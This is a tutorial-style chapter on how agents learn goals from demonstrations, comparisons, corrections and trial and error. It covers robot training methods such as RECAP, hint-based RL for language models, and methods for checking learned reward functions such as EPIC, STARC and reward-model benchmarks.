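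A mentor may be unavailable. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, considers an agent that can abstain for a reward of 0 or commit to an action whose reward is at most 1 but could be disastrously low. The agent starts with a policy that works in familiar situations. If new situations keep coming from one fixed distribution, it can make its average regret approach zero by being cautious in unfamiliar ones. If every situation is far from anything it knows, it has no safe way to find out when to commit. Abstaining also has to be safe, as it is for a household robot that can stay on its charger but not for a car on a motorway.

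In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), the agent learns from rewards but leaves exploration to trusted mentors. It follows a mentor for a while at random times, which become rarer, and also whenever its estimate of future reward falls too low. Otherwise it has little reason to try anything new, because it already gets close to the maximum reward and a new action could lose a great deal.

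### When a learner can surpass its teacher

An agent can become better than its teacher only if there is a way to rank behaviour that the teacher doesn't produce. A cloned policy is judged against the teacher's own actions, so at best it avoids the teacher's occasional slips. The guarantees for learning from a mentor are similarly limited, since they ensure only that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues cite a stronger 2019 result by Kosoy. If the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one, the agent can approach the best possible reward, though the proof assumes finitely many states and hypotheses.

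An agent that infers a goal can do better than the person it learned from. The owner with w = 3 walks around the rug for a return of −6. A robot that has inferred w and explored the room takes the gap behind the sofa for a return of −5. Silver and Sutton's ceiling therefore applies more to human data about how to act than to human data about what is wanted. The robot judges its routes by the reward function it inferred, so any error in that function limits it instead.

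Comparisons can teach only what people can recognise, but people don't have to be able to do the task themselves. They taught Hopper to do a backflip without performing one. If the owner compares plans on paper, though, they might reject the route behind the sofa because they expect the robot to get stuck. If that route is the best one, this prejudgement would keep the robot from learning it. If the owner compares finished trips instead, they can see that the robot arrived early and left the rug clean. Judging outcomes works less well when they take years to appear or happen where nobody is looking.

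A proof checker has neither weakness. The Lean kernel checks a short proof and a proof no person could follow equally strictly, so the standard doesn't weaken as the agent becomes more capable than people. Few human goals have a check like this.

The choice of method therefore depends on what a task provides:

| Situation | Method that suits it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A program can score success, and failed attempts are cheap | Reinforcement learning | The score covers everything that matters |
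| The same, but success is very rare | Practice that starts from demonstrations or from states the expert visited | An expert who can succeed at least once |
| Nobody can write a score, an expert can do the task, and conditions will stay the same | Behaviour cloning | Enough demonstrations, and small errors that don't grow |
| The same, but conditions will change | Inverse reinforcement learning | A sound human model, and a model of the environment or a safe place to practise |
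| People can recognise good results but not produce them | Comparisons | Raters who see what matters |
| The agent is already at work, and people can easily undo its mistakes | Corrections | Someone who is watching |
| Some mistakes are irreparable, and a safe mentor is available | Asking whenever a situation is unfamiliar | A reliable measure of similarity |
| Some mistakes are irreparable, and no mentor is available | Abstaining whenever a situation is unfamiliar | A safe way to do nothing |

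## Combining human evidence with trial and error

Developers rarely use only one of these methods. They usually start with demonstrations, so that the agent can succeed on some of its attempts. The agent then practises by trial and error to raise a score, and a person gives corrections or hints where it keeps failing.

### Who supplies the goal at each stage

A demonstration reflects the demonstrator's preferences even if nobody has put them into words. A robot that copies the owner's path around the rug stays off the rug without estimating w.

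Once practice begins, the goal comes from whoever defined the score. Suppose each step scores −1, and failing to reach the far side brings a large penalty. The copying robot starts with a score of −6. Eventually it cuts across the rug by accident and scores −4, and practice then makes crossing more common. The score rises, but an owner with w = 3 is now worse off by 4.

Someone could train the robot not to cross the rug by marking every trip across it as a failure, but only if they thought to check for it. A rising score is therefore evidence that the robot is getting better at whatever the score measures, not that the score takes the rug into account. The robot can also learn something about the goal from a correction, but mainly for situations like the one in which it was corrected.

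### How RECAP trains a robot on its own attempts

The company Physical Intelligence combined demonstrations, practice and corrections to teach robots to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe the robot model and its training method, RECAP. The model takes in camera images and a written instruction, and outputs arm movements. It first trains on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots, then on demonstrations of the task it will practise. After that, RECAP repeats three steps:

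1. The robot attempts the task many times. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an expert operator takes over to prevent or repair a mistake.
2. A value function trains on all the attempts so far. It learns to predict how many steps remain until the robot succeeds.
3. The policy trains on the same attempts, with a label on each action showing whether it was better than usual.

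The reward is the same as in the rug example, with −1 for each step and a large penalty for failure. The *advantage* measures how much better than usual an action was:

advantage = reward over the next 50 steps + predicted return after them − predicted return now

For example, the value function might predict that a shirt needs 400 more steps. If it predicts 320 more after the next 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 320 + 400 = 30, because the robot made 80 steps' worth of progress in 50. If the robot instead drops the shirt and the prediction rises to 450, the advantage is −100.

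RECAP usually sets the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's own actions count as good. For T-shirts, which the robot already folded reliably but slowly, only about the top 10% count. During training, the model's input includes the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", and the model learns which actions go with each. When the robot works, its input includes "Advantage: positive", so the model can learn from poor attempts without repeating them.

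RECAP labels every action in a human takeover as positive. This assumes that operators always act well, but in the ROVE experiments with humanoid robots, even skilled operators fumbled at first. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that takeovers are disruptive, vary in quality, and do little to improve speed. The team uses corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and leaves the finer details to practice.

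The table compares the final robots with the same model before practice.

| Task and time limit | Practice | Successes per hour | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts, 200 seconds | Two rounds of 300 unaided attempts | Up by 50% | Under 10% after the first round |
| Folding varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts, 500 seconds | 450 unaided attempts and 287 with corrections | More than doubled | About halved |
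| Making a double espresso, 200 seconds | 414 unaided attempts and 429 with corrections | More than doubled | About halved, to 10% or less |
| Assembling boxes, 600 seconds | Two rounds, each with 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections | Doubled | About 10% for folding and 10% for labelling |

Another test shows how closely the results of practice depend on which attempts are labeled successes. The original laundry task only required the robot to fold a garment and stack it. Amin and colleagues made the task stricter by counting a T-shirt as a success only if its collar faced up, and they chose a starting position in which the robot often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time. In the main text, they attribute this improvement to practice alone, but an appendix lists 658 episodes with corrections.

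### Practice shared by 96 robots

RECAP needs expert operators during much of its practice. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026) tested whether robots could keep improving without them. Its robots also started with demonstrations and corrections. After that, people only labelled each attempt, reset the scene and monitored safety. All the robots on a task contributed to one shared policy.

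The method has no value function. The policy trains only on actions from successful attempts, and failures determine which of those actions it trains on most:

1. When an attempt fails, the system takes up to three seconds of the recording from just before the end.
2. It searches the fleet's successful attempts for the ten passages with the most similar camera images and joint positions.
3. The policy trains more often on those passages, including about a second before and after each one.

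If one robot fails to line up a plug, for instance, the policy gets extra training on how other robots lined theirs up.

| Task | Robots in training | Failures before shared practice | Failures after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 14.2% | 1.7% |
| Plugging in a charger and unplugging the phone | 16 | 40.0% | 2.5% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 18.3% | 6.7% |
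| Packing a phone and accessories | 96 | 20.8% | 1.7% |

Each failure rate comes from 120 attempts on two robots that had contributed no training data. The improvement in flower arranging amounts to only one attempt, but the others are much larger.

Training a policy on its own successes can also make it worse. With eight robots, success rates at packing phones and assembling stools fell below their starting levels, perhaps because there were too few successes to cover all the ways of failing. With 16 robots, the full method raised success at packing phones from 79.2% to 86.7%, but choosing successful passages at random lowered it to 64.2%. With 96 robots, success reached 98.3%. Each robot practised for the same length of time, so larger fleets also had more data.

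On average, the new method's success rate was 11.5 percentage points higher than that of the study's own version of RECAP. However, that version had only one round of practice. In the box task, Amin and colleagues saw successes per hour fall after the first round and double only after the second.

Even without operators, training took a lot of human work, because people had to label the 9,834 attempts that the 96 robots completed in one working day. Each yes-or-no label covers about three minutes of a robot's work, so an attempt can count as a success despite a flaw that the labelling rules ignore.

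### Worked examples and practice in language models

Language models often learn in the same order, first by imitating worked solutions and then by practising on problems whose answers a program can check.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released two models, one trained without the first stage and one with it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight from general text prediction to reinforcement learning and learned to reason at length with no worked solutions to imitate. But its reasoning was often hard to read and switched between languages. The company started DeepSeek-R1 on a small set of readable examples before reinforcement learning. A program that checks only the final answer doesn't reward readability, so the model had to learn it from the examples and from an added reward for keeping to one language.

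Starting reinforcement learning without examples works less well for small models. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning has improved small models less than powerful ones, and that weaker models often find no correct solution to learn from.

Developers can also mix the two stages. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, describe methods that shift gradually from imitation to reinforcement learning, and others that use imitation only for problems the model fails. They note that imitation can prepare a model for reinforcement learning, but that a model that imitates the examples too closely may lose the variety needed to find better solutions.

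### Why practice stalls on hard problems

In a common form of reinforcement learning for language models, the model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt scores 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then uses a simple version of the advantage:

advantage of an attempt = its reward − average reward of the group

If one of the eight attempts is right, it has an advantage of 0.875, and each of the others has an advantage of −0.125. If all eight fail, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has only a 0.8% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. If a hint raises its success rate to one in ten, that chance rises to 57%.

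Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) studied this in *POPE* with a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. On more than half the problems in a widely used training set, the model found no correct answer in 32 attempts. Rewarding it for more varied word choices made its writing increasingly random but didn't help it solve more problems. Adding easier problems slowed its progress on the harder ones, because training kept improving the model on problems it could already solve. This effect is called *ray interference*.

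The POPE method gives the model the opening of a human-written solution and tells it to continue. For each problem, it tests openings of several lengths and keeps the shortest one from which the model succeeds at least once. The model practises equally often with and without these hints. A hint works much like starting the 20-choice door with some choices already made, but it needs only a few lines of text instead of a simulator.

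The table gives results for hard problems used in training and for AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

| Training | Hard problems, one attempt | Hard problems, best of 16 attempts | AIME 2025, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% |
| Practice on hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% |
| The same, with hints | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% |
| Practice on hard problems and 1,000 easy ones | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% |
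| The same, with hints | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% |
| Imitating full human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 33.9% |
| Imitating the hints and the model's own successful continuations | 5.1% | 24.5% | 38.1% |

When the training set contained just hard problems, hints raised success on a single attempt by only about 2 percentage points. They helped far more when it also included 1,000 easy problems, and practical training sets often mix easy and hard problems.

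### Hints compared with copying the whole solution

Imitating full human solutions lowered the AIME score by 14 percentage points. Qu and colleagues suggest that the human solutions disrupted the model's own, very different way of reasoning. The last two rows of the table involve no practice, but a model trained by imitation and then reinforcement learning solved almost no more hard problems than one trained by reinforcement learning alone.

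Imitation can work better when the examples come from another language model. Ji, Wang and colleagues tested this with agents that search the web in *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance* (2026). One agent imitated a larger search agent before practising. Another skipped imitation and practised with hints, which listed useful actions, such as searches, without the reasoning behind them. The two agents performed about equally well overall, and each did better on two of the four search benchmarks.

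In training, the second agent first attempted each task several times without hints. If every attempt failed, the system searched for the shortest list of actions that, given as a hint, led to a success. Records of actions are easier to collect than full explanations. Adding 10% irrelevant actions to these records did little harm, though adding 20% lowered the scores.

Jiang and colleagues instead have an expert model help in the middle of an answer, at the points where the learner is unsure:

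probability of next word = (1 − m) × learner's probability + m × expert's probability

The weight m rises from 0 to 1 as the learner becomes less certain, so the learner mostly writes on its own and gets help at points such as a choice between two approaches. Copying a whole expert solution would instead train it on every phrase, including those that reflect only the expert's style. Jiang and colleagues report gains on six mathematics benchmarks.

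### How a learner passes its demonstrators

The robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* succeeded in 97.3% of attempts on average, while people operating the same kind of robot by remote control averaged about 81%. When packing phones, the robots succeeded 98.3% of the time and people 75%. People can recognise a correctly packed phone even if they often fail to pack one by remote control, so the labels set a higher standard than the demonstrations. But remote control is awkward, so these results do not show that the robots were better than people using their own hands.

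Practice can also make a robot faster. RECAP rewards a quick success more than a slow one, even if no demonstration was that quick. As the robot began to fold T-shirts nearly as fast as the expert operators, they found it hard to give useful corrections, so practice on that task used only outcome labels.

Without labels or a score, going beyond the demonstrations is riskier. In *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025) reward an agent for resembling the expert and add a curiosity bonus, which is larger when a model trained on the demonstrations is worse at predicting what happens next. Their agents outperformed the experts on Atari games and simulated robot tasks, but the researchers warn that agents trained this way may pursue a goal that the demonstrations do not imply.

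In the rug room, the demonstrations never show the rug up close, so a curiosity bonus would encourage the robot to step on it. Suppose the robot has correctly inferred w = 3 but also gets a bonus b for each step on the rug. Crossing then has a return of −10 + 2b, which is better than −6 when b is above 2. The bonus depends on what the demonstrations contain, so repeated crossings would not reduce it.

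### Forgetting, copied mistakes and reliance on hints

Training on examples can make a model worse at other tasks. In experiments by Ji and colleagues, the agent that imitated and then practised scored 29.9% on difficult science questions and 76.3% on following instructions. The agent trained with practice alone scored 35.5% and 81.3%, and practice with hints did slightly better. Testing only web search would not have revealed this forgetting. RECAP reduces the related risk of gradual drift over several rounds by starting each round from the original pretrained model and retraining on all the task's data.

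An agent's copied mistakes are easiest to see early in practice, when it keeps repeating a wrong action from its examples. Kadkol and Wong (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, had a language model write programs for small grid-world tasks, such as finding a key and unlocking a door. The programs sometimes went in circles or skipped a step. Agents that first trained on the programs' successful runs tended to copy these mistakes and had to unlearn them. Discarding failed runs doesn't prevent this, because a successful run can still contain a detour.

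Kadkol and Wong's remedy is to teach the agent only how promising each situation is, so that every action in a situation has the same value at the start of practice. If an owner with w = 0 absent-mindedly walks around the rug, the robot can learn that being near the far side is good without starting out preferring the long way. Kadkol and Wong report that the agent learned faster even with deliberately damaged advice than with no advice.

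An agent that relies too much on hints does well with them but poorly without them. When Qu and colleagues told their model not to restate or revisit anything in the hint, it solved more problems with hints but did worse without them. Normally the model goes back over the hint as it reasons, which gives it practice with steps it could also reach without the hint.

Ji and colleagues found a similar problem when they stopped reserving hints for tasks on which every attempt had failed. Their agent's score on GAIA, a test of general assistants, fell from 35.9% to 24.3%, slightly below the 25.2% it reached with no hints at all. They also adjust each training update by this ratio:

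probability of a word without the hint / its probability with the hint

This makes training apply to how the agent acts without help. When they removed this part of the method, the score fell to 22.3%.

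## Checking whether the right goal was learned

Developers usually check a learned reward function by holding back some of the human choices, fitting the function to the rest, and counting how many of the held-back choices it predicts. A reward function can score almost perfectly on this test and still lead to bad behaviour, because a policy trained on it may do things that rarely appear in the data.

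### How a tiny error becomes a large loss

Suppose an owner with w = 3 has made 10,000 held-back comparisons. All but one are between crossing the rug and walking around it. The remaining one includes pushing the rug aside and going straight across in 5 steps. The owner hates this, so its true return is −20, but the reward model scores it at −5. If the model gets everything else right, its error rate is 0.01%. A robot trained on it will push the rug aside on every trip, for a true return 14 lower than walking around. If such comparisons were a hundred times rarer, the measured error would be a hundred times smaller, but the robot would still lose 14 per trip.

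Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that more data of the same kind may not help. They fitted a reward function to n comparisons using the Bradley–Terry model, and showed that its error on the kinds of comparison in the data shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. But they also constructed a problem with four actions in which an agent that picks the action with the highest learned reward gets, on average, at least 0.1 less true reward than the best action gives, however large n is.

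Their remedy is to lower an action's score when the comparisons cover it poorly. With this change, the shortfall in the same four-action problem shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This works only if the data cover the best action well enough. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) derives similar guarantees and notes that they become vacuous when the measure of missing coverage is infinite.

### What held-out choices can show

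Testing a reward function on human choices held out from training shows whether it has learned what people prefer among behaviours like those in the test. The test is more useful if it includes failures that look like successes, such as opening the wrong drawer.

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) evaluates models that score recordings of robots. In 28 tasks, the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, gave its top score to the most complete run 85% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice. Of 33 runs that had achieved nothing, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 15% at least as high as a typical full success, and the worst model scored 76% that high. Even 15% could be a serious problem if training makes those failures more common.

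### Whether confidence matches accuracy

A reward model also states how likely people are to prefer one option. It is *calibrated* if these probabilities match what people choose. *RewardUQ* gives the standard measure:

expected calibration error = average of | share of people who prefer the option − predicted probability |

If a model predicts a 98% chance that the owner will choose the way around, and the owner does so 90% of the time, the error is 8 percentage points.

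When a model is well calibrated, developers can tell which of its scores to rely on. When *WildReward* (2026) kept only the half of its predictions with the widest gaps between scores, accuracy rose to 87%. Accuracy and calibration often improve together. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), the most accurate of three models was right 91% of the time with a calibration error of 5%, while the least accurate was right 70% of the time with an error of 27%. But *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) found that a model may do well on one measure and poorly on the other.

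A calibrated model can still have the wrong goal. If the owner judges videos that hide the rug, a model with w = 0 predicts the owner's answers with exactly the right confidence. Poor calibration can also be harmless. If a model halves every cost, it predicts that an owner with w = 3 will walk around the rug 88% of the time instead of 98%, but a robot that plans with it takes the same routes as it would with the correct costs.

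### Measuring the distance between reward functions

In a benchmark, researchers often write the true reward function themselves, so they can compare a learned one with it. A good measure for this comparison ignores changes that don't affect which policy is best, such as doubling every reward or adding potential-based shaping. Subtracting one function from the other would be misleading because it would count these changes as errors.

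One simple method is to list some routes, calculate their returns under both reward functions, and correlate the results:

distance = √((1 − correlation) / 2)

The distance is 0 if the returns rise and fall together perfectly and 1 if they are exact opposites. Scale doesn't affect a correlation, and potentials cancel because all the routes share a start and an end.

| Route in the original room | Return if w = 3 | Return if w = 10 |
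|---|---|---|
| Around the rug, 6 steps | −6 | −6 |
| Over the rug | −10 | −24 |
| A wandering 12-step route that avoids the rug | −12 | −12 |

The distance between w = 3 and w = 10 is 0 with only the first two routes, but 0.5 with all three, where the correlation is also 0.5. The measure can detect a disagreement only if it appears in the routes being compared.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, used this method as a baseline. It can fail when runs start in different places, because the potentials no longer cancel. Their own measure, *EPIC*, compares single steps and removes the potential first:

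C(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + average of [γ · r(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γ · r(S, A, S′)]

Here the agent takes action a in state s and reaches s′. The average is over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. If a potential changes the reward for this step, it changes the average by an equal and opposite amount, so C stays the same. EPIC then correlates the values of C for the two rewards over a sample of steps and applies the distance formula above.

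Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret, even in an environment where actions have different effects. The strength of this guarantee depends on how well the sample covers the steps that the best policies take. They tested this in a maze where the agent must go around a wall to reach a goal. One reward function, called Mirage, was correct everywhere except at one remote spot, where it gave a higher reward than at the goal.

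| Reward function | Distance from the truth, random steps | Distance, random and expert steps | True return of a policy trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Learned from scores | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| Adversarial IRL, states only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| Adversarial IRL, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 |
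| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

Mirage looked better than any of the learned rewards on random steps, because those steps seldom reached the remote spot, but Mirage's flaw showed up in the mixed sample.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, proposed a family of distances with stronger guarantees. A STARC distance takes three steps:

1. It replaces each reward function with a standard version that has no potential and averages over where each action may lead.
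2. It divides each standard version by its overall size.
3. It measures the distance between the results.

The distance is zero only if both reward functions rank all policies in the same order. A small distance guarantees low regret, and a large one means that some policy change would look like an improvement under the learned reward but substantially reduce the true reward. On 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, a STARC distance correlated with regret at 0.86, compared with 0.78 for EPIC.

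STARC depends on how the environment works, so testers have to compute it for the environment where the agent will be used. Estimates from samples can also be far too high. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance was 0.90 between two equivalent reward functions, whose true distance is 0, and 1.71 between exact opposites. The estimates still put the reward functions in the expected order.

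Outside benchmarks, nobody has the true reward function to compare a learned one with. Gleave and colleagues suggest measuring the distances between rewards learned by different methods and giving more credence to large groups of rewards that are close together. Such agreement is weak evidence if the methods share data or assumptions, for the same reason that agreement within an ensemble is weak evidence.

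### Training a policy and judging what it does

Another test is to train a policy on the learned reward and have people judge the result. This can reveal problems that did not appear in any of the held-back choices, such as a rug pushed into a heap, as long as the judges can see them.

If people dislike the result, the reward function may be wrong, or training may have failed to optimise a good one. Developers can often tell which by checking the policy's score under the learned reward. A low score suggests that training failed, while a high score suggests that the reward function is probably wrong.

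The check should use a new policy, trained from scratch on the learned reward function. In the maze, the policies that adversarial IRL trained alongside its reward functions had true returns of −5.4 and −5.1, about as good as policies trained on the true reward. New policies trained on the finished reward functions did far worse, as the table shows. The reward functions were adequate for the steps the original policies took, but not for the steps a new policy tries early in training.

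*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that better policy performance does not by itself show that a reward is faithful to the intended goal. Longer training might expose an error that a short run missed. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that developers can stop training before the true reward starts to fall if they know a limit on how far the learned reward is from the true one. Stopping early may give up some improvement, and such a limit is hard to establish when only people know the goal.

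### Changing the room so that rival goals disagree

Suppose one robot has learned w = 3 and another has learned w = 10. In the original room, both walk around the rug, and the owner is happy with both. To tell them apart, testers need a room where the two goals lead to different routes. A robot crosses the rug when the way around is longer than 4 + 2w steps, which is 10 for the first robot and 24 for the second.

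| Steps in the way around | Robot with w = 3 | Robot with w = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Around | Around |
| 12, after a bookcase closes the usual way | Over the rug | Around |
| 30 | Over the rug | Over the rug |

Any detour of more than 10 and fewer than 24 steps will tell them apart. If testers don't know what a robot has learned, they can lengthen the detour until the robot changes its route. This narrows down the robot's w, just as choices in several rooms narrow down the owner's w.

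This test reveals the robot's goal, but the owner still has to say which route they want. If the owner's true value is w = 10, the first robot's crossing leaves them worse off by 12, so it is safer to run the test in a simulator or have the robot announce its route first.

Gleave and colleagues give a more general example. A user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent always goes to A, as the user wants, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst of the three. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the same idea during learning by choosing informative environments for the expert's demonstrations. The rewards it learns are more robust to changes in the effects of actions.

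Testers also have to distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill. When Gleave and colleagues moved the wall in their maze, policies trained in the original maze ran straight into it, whichever reward function they had been trained on. The researchers therefore trained new policies in the changed maze before judging the reward functions. The test also requires someone to think of the other goal the robot might have learned, so closing the way around would not reveal that the robot ignores a sleeping cat.

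### How well benchmark scores predict training results

Developers of language models rely heavily on public benchmarks of held-out choices. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, and for most of them a reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four.

Malik and colleagues first tested 113 reward models by having each choose the best of 16 answers from a fixed language model. Benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. They then used 17 reward models to train a language model with PPO. The benchmark helped identify the weakest ones, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similar results. Some high scorers did much worse because they had started from a different model than the language model in training, or had learned from different prompts. For example, reward models built from Llama Instruct worked badly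 for training a Tülu 3 model, although both descend from the same base model. They therefore advise developers to copy the recipe behind a top reward model instead of using the model itself.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the difference between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the quality of the policy trained with it the "proxy gap". *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) explains part of this gap. Training mainly favours answers that score above the policy's current average and that the policy already writes fairly often, so a scoring error on an answer it almost never writes has little effect.

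Some reward model errors help training, though an ordinary accuracy score counts them as mistakes. Suppose the best answer deserves 1 but is rare, and a common, mediocre one deserves 0.8. With correct scores, training can get stuck on the mediocre answer for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the policy reaches the best answer sooner.

Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model in place of human judgement. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the language model's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Accuracy usually predicted improvement better, though still not well, when they ignored errors that were probably harmless.

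A reward model can also choose the right answer for a bad reason. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons. Two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. A language model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even though its reward kept rising. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices had unsound reasons, such as preferring a reply for its bullet points instead of its kindness. The figure for Qwen3-14B was 40%.

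Across the reward models that Lai and colleagues trained with, ordinary accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the final results. The correlation rose to between 0.92 and 0.96 when they counted a choice as correct only if the reason given for it was also sound, as judged by another language model, Gemini 3 Pro. This is promising but needs wider testing, because they compared few reward models and had trained some of them to give sound reasons.

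Two further reports describe ways accuracy can mislead. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a language model trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its scores largely by writing longer answers, while lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter judge was accurate on a fixed test but gave nearly the same score to every answer in a group, so the policy had little to learn from. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge produced a better policy. Developers can catch both problems early by running the reward model on the policy's own answers during a short trial training run.

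### From symptom to remedy

Collecting more data is only one possible response to a failed test, and often not the right one.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on held-out choices keep falling as evidence is added | Too little evidence | More data of the same kind |
| The model ranks options correctly but is too sure or not sure enough | A wrong β | Another human model, with β fitted separately for each kind of signal |
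| Predictions are good, but people dislike what the trained policy does | The data don't cover what the policy does | Different data: judgements of the policy's own highest-scoring behaviour |
| The policy scores poorly even under the learned reward | Failed training | Fix the training before changing the reward |
| Several goals fit equally well and disagree only in a new environment | Evidence that can't separate them | Different data: choices or answers about environments where they disagree |
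| Estimates of the same goal differ from room to room | A wrong human model, or a wrong model of the room | Another human model, after checking the facts about the room |
| Raters change their answers after seeing a full recording | Raters who saw only part of what happened | Different data, or a human model that scores only what raters saw |
| Errors persist however much evidence arrives, and cluster on certain occasions | A missing feature, such as the cat | More candidate goals that include it |
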